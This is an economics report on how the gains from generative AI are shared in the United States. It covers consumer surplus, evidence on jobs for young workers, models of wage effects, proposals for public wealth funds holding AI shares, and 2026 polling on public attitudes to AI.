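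Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put such questions to representative samples of American adults in two waves.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a month's access | $98 | $124.50 |
| Value to the median user | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adult users | 98 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

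The last row is the average monthly value times twelve times the number of users. The average is far above the median because a minority of users value the assistants very highly. In 2025, 44% of users would have given them up for a month for $1, while 12% would have refused $400, according to figures presented by Avinash Collis, one of the economists on the team. That 12% accounts for at least half of the $98 average. If every user had valued access at the median in 2026, the yearly surplus would have been about $16 billion instead of $172 billion.

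The total is probably too high for two more reasons. People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Some of the value also comes from keeping up with others. A student might turn down $200 to give up an AI assistant while classmates keep theirs, but might not mind if nobody had one.

Collis estimates that U.S. consumers received $97 billion of the gain from these tools in 2024, or about 93%, while the companies received about $7 billion in revenue. The consumers' share may have been even higher, because he counts all revenue as the companies' gain without subtracting their costs. His estimate is close to Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep very little of the value they create. But the investors who valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026 must expect AI companies to earn much more than they do now, and some of that money will have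 to come from users.

### Who uses them

Despite free access, workers with more education use AI more. In the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2025, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high-school education or less (cited in Barr, 2026). So the consumer surplus has so far gone disproportionately to people who already earned more.

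Less educated people won't necessarily lose more at work because of AI. Barr points out that if AI mostly replaces workers, people whose jobs it can't do are better off, but if it mostly makes workers more productive, those same people are left behind. Workers who used AI were more likely to say it would improve their careers than replace their jobs, but people who expect AI to harm them have less reason to use it.

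Price matters more for differences in use between countries. A $20 monthly subscription would cost 12% of average output per person in sub-Saharan Africa and 0.3% in the United States. Free versions remove that obstacle, but people still need a phone, electricity, an internet connection and an assistant that works well in their language. Someone in Lagos who has these could still use an assistant within months of its release, while farmers in Africa waited about twenty years for suitable new seeds.

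### Early experiments at work

The first experiments suggested that AI would help weaker workers most. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked college-educated professionals to write short reports and analyses, then gave some of them ChatGPT for a second round. In their 2023 paper, they found that ChatGPT cut the time needed by 40% and improved quality by 18%, with the biggest gains among those who had done worst without it.

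Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a similar pattern in a call centre, in a study released in 2023 and published in 2025. Staff with an AI assistant solved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and low-skilled workers solved 34% more, while the output of the most experienced hardly changed.

In other tasks, AI helps skilled people more. In a university debating competition, better debaters were 12% more likely to win when they used AI, while weaker ones gained little, according to a study by Roldán Monés described in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025). *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* distinguishes prediction, such as guessing which fix will solve a customer's problem, from judgment, such as deciding what matters and which suggestion is worth using. AI replaces human prediction, which helps people who were bad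 at it, but it also makes judgment more valuable, which gives an advantage to people who already had good judgment.

The same distinction between prediction and judgment applies across countries. Call-centre wages in India could rise relative to those in the United States, because AI closes gaps in prediction. Work that depends on judgment could become more concentrated in places that already have skilled workers and strong research institutions. The evidence for this second effect is thin. The article originally also cited a paper by Aidan Toner-Rogers on AI and scientific discovery, but removed it after MIT said it had no confidence in the research.

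All of these experiments used AI that is now several years old and that advised a person, who then did the work. OpenAI now sells subscribers an agent called Dots that runs all the time. An employer with capable agents may not need a beginner to do the work with AI advice.

### Why faster work may not raise pay

Speeding up one task speeds up the whole job much less, as with the stages of drug development. Someone who writes for 10 hours of a 40-hour week saves only 10% of the week if writing takes 40% less time.

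Who benefits from even that saving depends on what workers could earn elsewhere and how many the employer still needs. Suppose a call centre pays $8 for each problem solved. A beginner solves two an hour and earns $16, and a veteran solves three and earns $24. An AI assistant raises the beginner's output by 34%, to 2.68 problems an hour, but doesn't help the veteran.

Beginners' other job offers still pay $16 an hour, so the company can hire them at that rate and pay about $6 for each problem they solve. The veteran's three problems an hour are now worth only about $18, because the company could pay beginners that much to solve them. The pay gap shrinks from $8 to $2 an hour because the veteran earns $6 less, while the beginner earns the same. The saving goes to customers if call centres compete on price, and to the owners if they don't.

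Some jobs may also disappear. A company that needs to solve 1,000 problems an hour would need 500 beginners without the AI assistant and 373 with it. All 500 would keep their jobs only if cheaper service brought in 34% more calls. Cheap yarn increased demand for British weavers in this way, and their pay rose until machines could weave. Beginners' pay would also rise if other employers wanted to hire them because they worked faster, or if a union bargained for part of the savings.

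### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same group of companies. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, and call the top ones, such as software development and customer service, "exposed" to AI. They first published the results in August 2025, and the latest version covers data up to June 2026.

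| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the data | +6% |
| Workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

Employment in jobs exposed to AI is still growing overall, so AI has not caused a general loss of work. But employment of young people in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of other young workers (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in exposed jobs have no comparable gap.

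Companies are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has hardly changed. The pattern also varies with how people use AI. Anthropic sorts requests to Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but not in those where they mostly work with Claude. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more collaborative use.

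Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen think AI may more easily replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which new graduates have, than knowledge from experience, which they lack. If they are right, AI would hurt a different group of workers than the computers of the 1980s and 1990s, which mostly took over the work of people with less education.

They also warn that the data don't prove AI is the cause. Young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the difference to about 9 points. Also allowing for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8, which could be due to chance. Something other than AI might be hurting jobs for new graduates. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, allowing for education would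 also hide part of AI's effect. The same gap appears in jobs that don't need a degree, which makes AI a more likely cause.

Higher interest rates can't easily explain why the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Young workers in exposed jobs had done unusually well during the pandemic, but that advantage had disappeared by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a return to normal. However, the ADP data include few very small companies and show a larger gap than national surveys do.

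### Evidence of small or no effects

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to study unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, when some business leaders expected a very bad year for them. The rate was no higher than in earlier summers, and it hadn't risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including recent graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate hadn't increased significantly either.

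The two findings can both be true. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer and now works in a shop isn't counted as unemployed, but is missing from the exposed occupations. In the ADP data, employment of all 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 2%, because growth in other jobs made up for most of the loss. A graduate who has to settle for such a job may earn much less for years, so low unemployment doesn't show that young workers are unharmed.

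In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or advance, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). But 3% is fewer than 40 people, and workers often don't know why an employer let them go. They also can't report losing a job that a company never advertised.

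The loss seems to be in white-collar jobs. The United States has about 1.5 million fewer of them than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019, according to a November report (described in Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report is by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that a former commerce secretary co-founded. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

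The 1.5 million figure is weak evidence about AI. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT came out, when few companies could have reorganised around it, and employers had hired unusually many office workers during the pandemic. Comparing industries is fairer. Where companies use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the economy, the share hardly changed.

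Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain. Together, the studies suggest that AI has probably reduced hiring for some entry-level office jobs but has not yet reduced employment overall. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026), American unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, although employers added only 29,000 jobs that month.

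Workers have a harder time getting a share of AI's gains when hiring is weak. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that governments should use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services, because workers with several offers can ask for more. American pay grew fast in the late 1990s, when unemployment was very low, which fits his argument.

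### Barr's two scenarios

Barr describes one future in which AI narrows inequality and another in which AI widens it, and says nobody can yet tell which is more likely.

In the hopeful scenario, AI gives millions of people the tutoring, coaching and programming help that only the rich or well-educated used to have. Less experienced workers gain the most, as they did in the early experiments. People with a good idea but no training in accounting or programming can start a business. New kinds of work also appear. One cited example is 12 million Americans earning a full-time living as social media influencers. That would be about one in fourteen American workers, which is hard to believe, though past technologies did create jobs that nobody had predicted.

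In the other scenario, AI replaces many workers, including young graduates, and a few companies control it. Developing AI takes huge amounts of data and computing power, which favours large companies, and the leaders could get further ahead by using AI to build better AI. Most of the profits would go to the leading companies' owners, while companies without access to the best models would fall behind, along with their staff.

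Barr thinks education and competition will do much to decide between the two. His case for education draws on Goldin and Katz's race between education and technology. He expects curiosity, common sense and judgment to matter at least as much as technical skill. But people learn much of their judgment at work, and the ADP data show that companies are hiring less often for the jobs where workers would learn it.

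Evidence on competition is more encouraging, since a thirteenfold yearly fall in price suggests that no company can yet keep rivals out.

### Three kinds of worker

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, built a model in which parts of both scenarios happen at once, to different people. It sorts workers by how AI affects their work:

- Substitutable workers do tasks that AI can also do, such as routine programming, translation or customer service.
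- Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build AI and are also useful elsewhere.
- Other workers, such as nurses, teachers and managers, neither build AI nor compete with it, but may use it.

If AI can do a worker's task, a company won't pay the worker more than the AI costs. When AI gets cheaper, pay falls for all such substitutable workers, including those who keep their jobs. Workers who complement AI gain because AI companies and other employers compete to hire them. Other workers' pay rises in line with the whole economy.

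The pay gap between the first two groups depends only on how productive AI is. Suppose building AI takes complementary and substitutable labour in equal measure. With competition, the price of AI equals the cost of making it:

price of AI = √(complementary wage × substitutable wage) ÷ (0.5 × productivity of AI).

Since the substitutable wage equals the price of AI, we can put it on both sides and rearrange:

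complementary wage ÷ substitutable wage = (0.5 × productivity of AI)².

Doubling AI's productivity therefore quadruples the gap. The formula doesn't include the number of workers of each kind, so training some substitutable workers as engineers wouldn't narrow the gap while companies are still switching to AI.

The table applies Jackson and Kanik's equations to an invented country with equal numbers of each kind of worker. All workers earn $50,000 at first, and each kind is equally important in making goods and services.

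| Productivity of AI, relative to when companies first find it worth using | Substitutable workers | Complementary workers | Other workers (also the average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1.4 times | $34,700 | $69,300 | $52,000 |
| 1.7 times | $27,500 | $82,500 | $55,000 |
| 10.4 times | $50,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |

By the third row, AI has taken over every substitutable task outside the AI industry. Average pay has risen by 10%, but substitutable workers, a third of the total, have lost almost half of their pay. After that, all three wages grow at the same rate, so substitutable workers get back to $50,000 only when average pay has doubled. This is a longer and deeper fall in pay than the one in British cotton.

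The gains are large enough to compensate substitutable workers. In the third row, a 27% tax on complementary workers would bring substitutable workers back to $50,000, and a 33% tax would give everyone $55,000. The 27% tax could shrink later and disappear by the last row, because keeping someone at $50,000 takes a smaller share of a richer country's income. The tax that equalizes incomes would have to stay at 33%.

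The model assumes everyone always has a job, so all the harm shows up as lower pay. In the ADP data, the harm has shown up as fewer jobs and hardly at all in pay. Companies may cut hiring first because staff resent pay cuts, in which case lower pay for new workers could come later. The model also assumes that building AI will always need people. If AI increasingly builds AI, as Barr expects, engineers could become substitutable too. And because competition sends all income to workers in the model, it leaves out the owners of chips and data centres.

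### What a monopoly would change

Jackson and Kanik also consider what would happen if a single company controlled AI. That company would charge more, so other companies would adopt AI more slowly and the country would produce less.

A monopoly on AI protects some workers' pay. Suppose a translator earns $20 an hour and AI could do the same work at a cost of $10. Competition among AI companies would push both the price and the translator's pay down to $10. A monopolist might charge $18, so the translator's pay would fall only to $18, and the monopolist would make a profit of $8 for each hour of translation that AI did. Engineers would gain less than under competition, because the monopolist would build less AI and hire fewer of them.

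Pay would therefore be more equal, but total income would be lower, and part of it would go to the monopolist's shareholders. At first, a profit tax alone couldn't fully compensate substitutable workers, because the monopolist's profit would grow more slowly than these workers' losses, so the government would also have to tax complementary workers. Later, as AI improved, the profit would be large enough to cover all the compensation.

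If the government capped the price at the competitive level or taxed away all the profit, complementary workers would be better off, even after paying for the compensation. Jackson and Kanik accept that neither policy may be politically possible.

Today's market looks much more like the competitive case. Prices are falling fast, which helps people who use AI assistants but hurts those whose work the assistants can do, and there is little monopoly profit to compensate those workers.

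## Plans to give the public a share in AI companies

Many AI companies make no taxable profit, but investors already value the largest at trillions of dollars. Some politicians and AI executives therefore want to give the public shares in these companies. Most of their plans involve a *public wealth fund*, which holds shares or other assets for citizens and pays them dividends or helps pay for public services. Such a fund would let people who own few or no shares gain when the companies rise in value.

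### Alaska and Norway

In 1976, shortly before oil began to flow from Alaska's far north, voters changed the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund receives at least a quarter of the state's royalties, the fees that oil companies pay for oil on state land. The state may spend the fund's earnings but not the royalties paid in. The fund invests around the world and is worth more than $89 billion, according to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a similar fund that would own AI shares.

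Since 1982 the fund has paid an equal yearly dividend to almost everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year, including children. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the U.S. Senate bill *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. A family of four therefore received $13,136 in 2022 and $4,000 in 2025.

The changes are partly political. A fixed formula set the dividend until 2016, when the governor cut it by about half after oil prices fell. The state's Supreme Court then ruled that lawmakers could set it each year. They now withdraw roughly $5,000 per resident from the fund every year and spend most of it on schools and other services. Alaskans also gain because the state has no income tax or sales tax.

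Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied the dividend's effect on work in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had matched it closely before 1982. The share of people with a job didn't measurably change, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people probably worked less because they had more money, while others found jobs because their neighbours were spending more. A national payment funded by AI shares might create fewer jobs, since the money would come from other Americans' wealth rather than from selling oil to other states. The study can't show what people would do if the payment were large enough to live on.

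In *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016), Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans a year out of poverty, or about 2 to 3% of the population.

Norway has a much larger fund and pays no dividend. Its government set up the fund in 1990 to invest its oil revenue, and it now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or nearly $12,000 per citizen, through its ordinary budget, so Norwegians benefit through public services and lower taxes.

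Both governments already owned the oil, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out. AI companies belong to their shareholders, so a government that wants a stake has to buy shares, take them through a tax or persuade the owners to give them up.

### The plans for AI

Altman proposed an early version in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Every year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. All adults would receive equal amounts. Altman assumed that American companies and land would double in value within ten years and estimated that each adult would then get about $13,500 a year. If a company paid its tax in new shares, its original owners would own about 78% of it after ten years and about half after 28.

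OpenAI's newer plan is less specific. Its April 2026 paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund, partly paid for by AI companies, that would invest in AI developers and in businesses that use AI. The fund could pay its returns to households (Deutscher, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, 2026). The paper also suggests higher taxes on corporate income and large capital gains, and possibly on "automated labor" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" (*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

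President Trump told reporters in June 2026 that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that he was considering dividends. He had been discussing the idea with technology executives for more than a year, according to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives*.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, a stake worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to give the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, but Google, Meta and Anthropic hadn't said they would (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). A week later Altman told CNBC that the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

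Amodei puts more weight on taxes. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, he would consider a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts, investment accounts for every citizen. In a scenario with 5% unemployment, his company would open existing accounts of this kind to more people and more types of investment.

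The United States already has a limited version of such a plan. In 2025 Congress created "Trump accounts" for children, with $1,000 from the government for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 7% annual return, that grows to about $3,400 in 18 years, or about $173,000 if the family adds the maximum of $5,000 every year. Such accounts could therefore widen the wealth gap unless the government puts in most of the money.

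Sanders's bill, introduced on June 18, goes much further. Companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robots would pay a one-time tax of half their shares. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would first have to split off their AI business. A company with 100 shares worth $10 each would issue 100 more and give them to the fund. Because the company would receive no money for the new shares, it would still be worth $1,000, so each share would fall to $5 and the existing owners would lose half the value of their holdings. Whenever the company issued more shares later, it would also have to give the fund the same number.

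None of these plans had become law by November 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in the current Congress, and it will otherwise lapse in early January. Altman has told Sanders that he wants the public to own shares in AI companies but can't support 50%, according to Fortune (2026).

Trump still had no detailed plan in the autumn. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told TIME he wouldn't nationalise AI companies, but said of taking shares, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company. Trump's model is the stake of about 10% that the government took in the chip maker Intel in exchange for promised grants. He says it has made the government about $60 billion, but there is no national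 fund to pass such gains on to households.

### How much each American would get

Sanders's office estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year. That would be $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of about 340 million Americans. The table compares this with smaller stakes and worse results. The second row assumes that all companies covered by the bill give 5% instead of 50%.

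| Case | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone gives 5% of its shares | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| All companies covered by the bill give 5% | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| Sanders's estimate for his bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| The same, but shares fall by a quarter | $5.25 trillion | $262.5 billion | $772 |
| The same, but the fund can spend only company dividends of 0.5% | $7 trillion | $35 billion | $103 |
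| The same, but companies pay no dividends | $7 trillion | $0 | $0 |

The last two rows show the bill's biggest problem. The fund may not sell its shares, so its only income is dividends, and Sanders concedes that many AI companies make no profit. Technology companies usually reinvest their profits, and a 5% payout is about ten times what they typically pay (Cameron, 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*). To give the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total, because the other shareholders would receive the same amount.

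Selling 5% of the fund's shares each year would solve the cash problem, but the fund would no longer hold half of the votes after the first sale, and its stake in the companies would fall to 30% after ten years. Cameron argues that the government therefore can't both control the companies and spend the gains for long. Congress could borrow the money instead, but taxpayers would lose money if the shares gained less in value than the interest on the debt.

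Sanders's Senate office promises in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the government. The government would indeed have paid nothing for its shares, but households that relied on the payment would get less, as the fourth row shows. Congress could also spend the money on health care, education or housing instead, so the payment would depend on politics, as it does in Alaska.

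Most Americans would still gain if they received the full amount, although people with retirement accounts would lose something first. Seven large technology companies make up about a third of the value of America's main share index. A worker with $35,000 in shares might therefore have about $11,700 in companies like these, and would lose up to $5,800 if the tax took half of the companies' value. The real loss would be smaller, because the tax would cover only their AI businesses. Making up a $5,800 loss would take almost six yearly payments, while someone with no shares would gain from the first payment.

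A thousand dollars would matter to a poor family but do little for someone who lost a career to AI. In a hypothetical country used to illustrate Jackson and Kanik's model, workers whose tasks AI took over lost $22,500 a year, and this payment would replace less than 5% of that. Paying everyone $10,000 a year would require a $68 trillion fund, which is more than the value of all the shares and mutual funds that American households own.

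However, a fund that owns AI shares would grow when workers need it most. If AI replaced many workers and made its owners very rich, the value of the shares and the payments would both rise. If AI disappointed investors, the payments would shrink, but more people would keep their jobs. This is a good argument for giving the public shares before anyone knows how much work AI will take over.

### Taxing profits or capital gains instead

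The government already takes 21% of corporate profits. Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion in a year. It pays $2.1 billion in tax and has $7.9 billion left, so a 5% stake would bring the public at most $395 million in dividends. Raising the tax rate by four percentage points would bring in $400 million, and the company would have to pay it even if it paid no dividends. A 50% stake is equivalent to raising the rate from 21% to about 60%.

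A tax on profits is therefore a simpler way to collect cash from a profitable company. It also covers companies that profit from using AI, not only those that build it, and the government doesn't have to decide which businesses count as AI. Shares are better when a company makes no profit yet but investors expect it to make a lot later. They give the public a claim on part of that expected profit, which a later Congress can't remove just by cutting the tax rate, although it could sell the shares.

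Capital gains taxes apply to some of this wealth, but only when owners sell. Anthropic's earlier owners gained about $240 billion on paper on its first day of trading and will owe no federal tax on the gains from any shares they keep. They can also borrow against the shares, and heirs owe no tax on gains made before they inherited. Raising the rate without changing these rules would give owners another reason not to sell.

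Which assets to tax or own matters as much as the method. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models a future in which AI can do every essential task better than people. In the model, software is easy to copy, so the equipment it runs on, such as chips and robots, becomes the scarce resource, and nearly all income goes to its owners. The paper concludes that the most effective policies would give everyone a share of this capital, or a basic income funded by taxes on it. Trammell and Patel also favour taxing capital if machines replace workers.

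If Growiec and his colleagues are right, a 5% stake in a few AI developers could miss most of the gains, which would go to the owners of chips and data centres. Sanders's bill covers chips and data centres. But the model leaves out how investors react to taxes, so Albrecht's warning that they might build fewer machines still applies.

### When the government owns the companies it regulates

A government that owns AI shares has a reason to protect their price. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, and its export controls forced Anthropic to switch off two models. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake would give officials a financial interest in such decisions. Blocking the release of a model they thought was dangerous would lower the value of the government's own shares.

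The government already gains from company profits through taxes, so it is never a neutral regulator. A 5% stake in a company would increase the government's interest in its profits by about as much as raising the tax rate by four percentage points. But a tax applies to all companies, while a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour it over Anthropic or Google. Share prices also react to a regulator's decision within minutes, long before the decision affects tax revenue. Equal stakes in every AI developer would remove the reason to favour one of them, but officials would still have a reason to be lenient with the whole industry.

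Norway largely avoids the problem because its fund invests only abroad and spreads its money over thousands of companies. Its government rarely regulates the companies it partly owns.

Sanders's bill would instead use the shares to control the companies through a seven-member commission. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by leaders of Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own shares in AI companies. The commission would appoint directors and could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit. This would make the government less likely to protect profits at the expense of safety, but investors would pay less for companies run this way, so the fund would probably be worth less than $7 trillion.

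Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have an incentive never to let the companies fail. A government that had promised every voter a yearly payment from AI shares would find it harder to let an AI company collapse. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still use other money.

Some critics also question the companies' motives. Zuckerman argues that a fund may mainly protect them from regulation and competition, and Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) notes that a stake could improve OpenAI's relations with the government and reduce public hostility. Trump has said people will like AI better if they share in its success. Shares offered for selfish reasons can still benefit the public, but at $6 per American a year, OpenAI's 5% would be a cheap way to avoid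 strict regulation. The public should be wary of any deal that offers shares in return for lighter rules.

### Effects on investment

Taking shares could also discourage people from building AI companies. Suppose investors put $100 million into a new company that has a one in ten chance of making their stake worth $2 billion and otherwise fails. On average they get back $200 million. If the fund took half of every successful company, they would on average get back only their original $100 million, and they would probably invest elsewhere. If the fund took 5%, they would still get back $190 million on average.

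Taxing value that companies have already created does less harm, because investors can't undo past investments. But Sanders's tax would also apply to every company that later passes $200 million in AI sales, so new investors would expect to pay it. A company with sales just under that limit would have a strong reason to stop growing.

Critics of the bill told The Center Square, an American news service, that it would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill would still tax companies that moved abroad if their managers stayed in the United States or most of their shareholders remained the same. It couldn't stop founders from starting their next company in another country.

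Sanders might accept some loss of investment because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But slower growth would reduce the payments, so his two goals conflict. Altman's 2021 plan would discourage new companies less, since investors would give up 2.5% a year instead of half at once, but their total loss over several decades would be similar.

### People outside the United States

These American plans would all pay Americans. But Sanders justifies his bill by arguing that AI was built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", and most people live outside the United States. Sharing the $350 billion equally among the world's 8.2 billion people would give each about $43 a year. That is 2 to 3% of output per person in sub-Saharan Africa, while the $1,029 payment is a little over 1% of output per person in the United States.

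Other governments can't easily tax the shareholders of American companies. Growiec and colleagues show that whether foreigners or self-directed AI systems receive the income from AI makes no difference to inequality within a country, because the country's people lose that income either way. A government could still tax the sale of AI services inside its borders, as several countries already do with online advertising. But this would raise the price of AI for its own citizens or lead companies to withdraw.

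Countries can also buy shares, as Norway does. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns part of many American technology companies, so Norwegians have a public stake in the AI boom that most Americans lack. But Norway bought those shares with oil money, and most poor countries have no comparable income to invest.

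## Inequality and public support for AI in the United States in 2026

President Trump believes that people would like AI better if they shared in its success. If he is right, people who are left out may like it less. Those who see AI's owners getting much richer while their own pay stalls have reason to doubt that they will benefit. If enough of them stop supporting AI, politicians may restrict it.

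Americans' opinion of AI worsened in 2026, and the wealth gap grew. But people also worry about AI's effects on jobs, safety, schools and electricity bills, so the timing alone doesn't show that inequality lowered their opinion of it.

### What the polls found

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys of randomly chosen people. All five found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI. The table shows four of the surveys.

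| Survey, 2026 | Adults | Question, in short | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 3,488 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 9% | 52% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May | 3,270 | Does AI do more good or more harm? | 9% | nearly 40% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 | Will AI do more good or more harm? | 34% | 55% |
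| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 | Will AI's impact on the country over the next decade be positive or negative? | 17% | 42% |

Pew's positive figure is much lower than Quinnipiac's partly because Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose. In the fifth survey, by Ipsos in October, 17% of 2,545 adults called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Americans' opinion of AI has become more negative. When Pew first asked, in 2021, about twice as many people were mainly concerned about AI as mainly excited, and the ratio is now more than five to one. According to Semafor, 31% of people told Gallup in 2025 that AI does "more harm than good".

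The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly and roughly a quarter at about the right speed. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half wanted promoting innovation to be a high priority, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

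None of these questions mentions inequality. The polls that include questions about who will gain mostly rely on volunteers who join online panels, so their percentages are less reliable.

### Who people expect to gain

In a May poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) asked how likely AI was to create economic gains that benefit everyone. Of the respondents, 8% said very likely, 28% said somewhat likely and 64% said it was unlikely.

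The answers closely match people's general view of AI. Among those who thought shared gains unlikely, 69% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with about 19% of the others, calculated from YouGov's figures. The gap was a little smaller for worry about jobs. Of those who were very worried that AI would replace a job their family depends on, 74% were pessimistic, compared with 35% of those who weren't worried at all.

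Adults under 30 worried most about jobs in this poll, with 60% somewhat or very worried. Yet they were also the most likely to expect everyone to gain (45%) and to be optimistic (33%). So optimism went with an expectation of shared gains, even in the age group most worried about jobs. In the Gallup survey, however, nearly half of adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good, a higher share than among older people.

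These links don't prove that doubts about whether the gains will be shared cause pessimism about AI. Someone who dislikes AI for another reason will probably give pessimistic answers to every question about it. The question also asks about gains for "everyone", so a person who expects large gains for most people and losses for a few should answer that this is unlikely.

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, asked a similar question in March. In *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), it reports that 56% of 2,716 people distrusted leaders in government and technology who say AI will benefit everyone, while 36% trusted them. More people (67%) distrusted the claim that AI won't cause widespread job losses.

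*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, calls the Blue Rose report a Democratic "messaging document." The report does end by measuring which messages win votes for Democrats, so its more loaded questions should be read with care. The question about trust is fairer, and its result resembles YouGov's, though some respondents may distrust the leaders rather than the claim. Wording also made a large difference. When Blue Rose asked about the "future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. When it asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic.

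The share of Americans who expect AI to help economic growth rose from 47% in autumn 2025 to 59% in summer 2026, so doubts about growth can't easily explain the fall in support. The figures come from Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that ranks companies by how they treat the public. Its chief executive said people understand the economic benefits but "need convincing that they stand to benefit from the gains". However, people seem to distinguish growth from the economy as a whole, which may include jobs and prices. When YouGov asked about AI's effects on "the economy" around the start of June, 41% expected mostly negative effects and 17% mostly positive ones.

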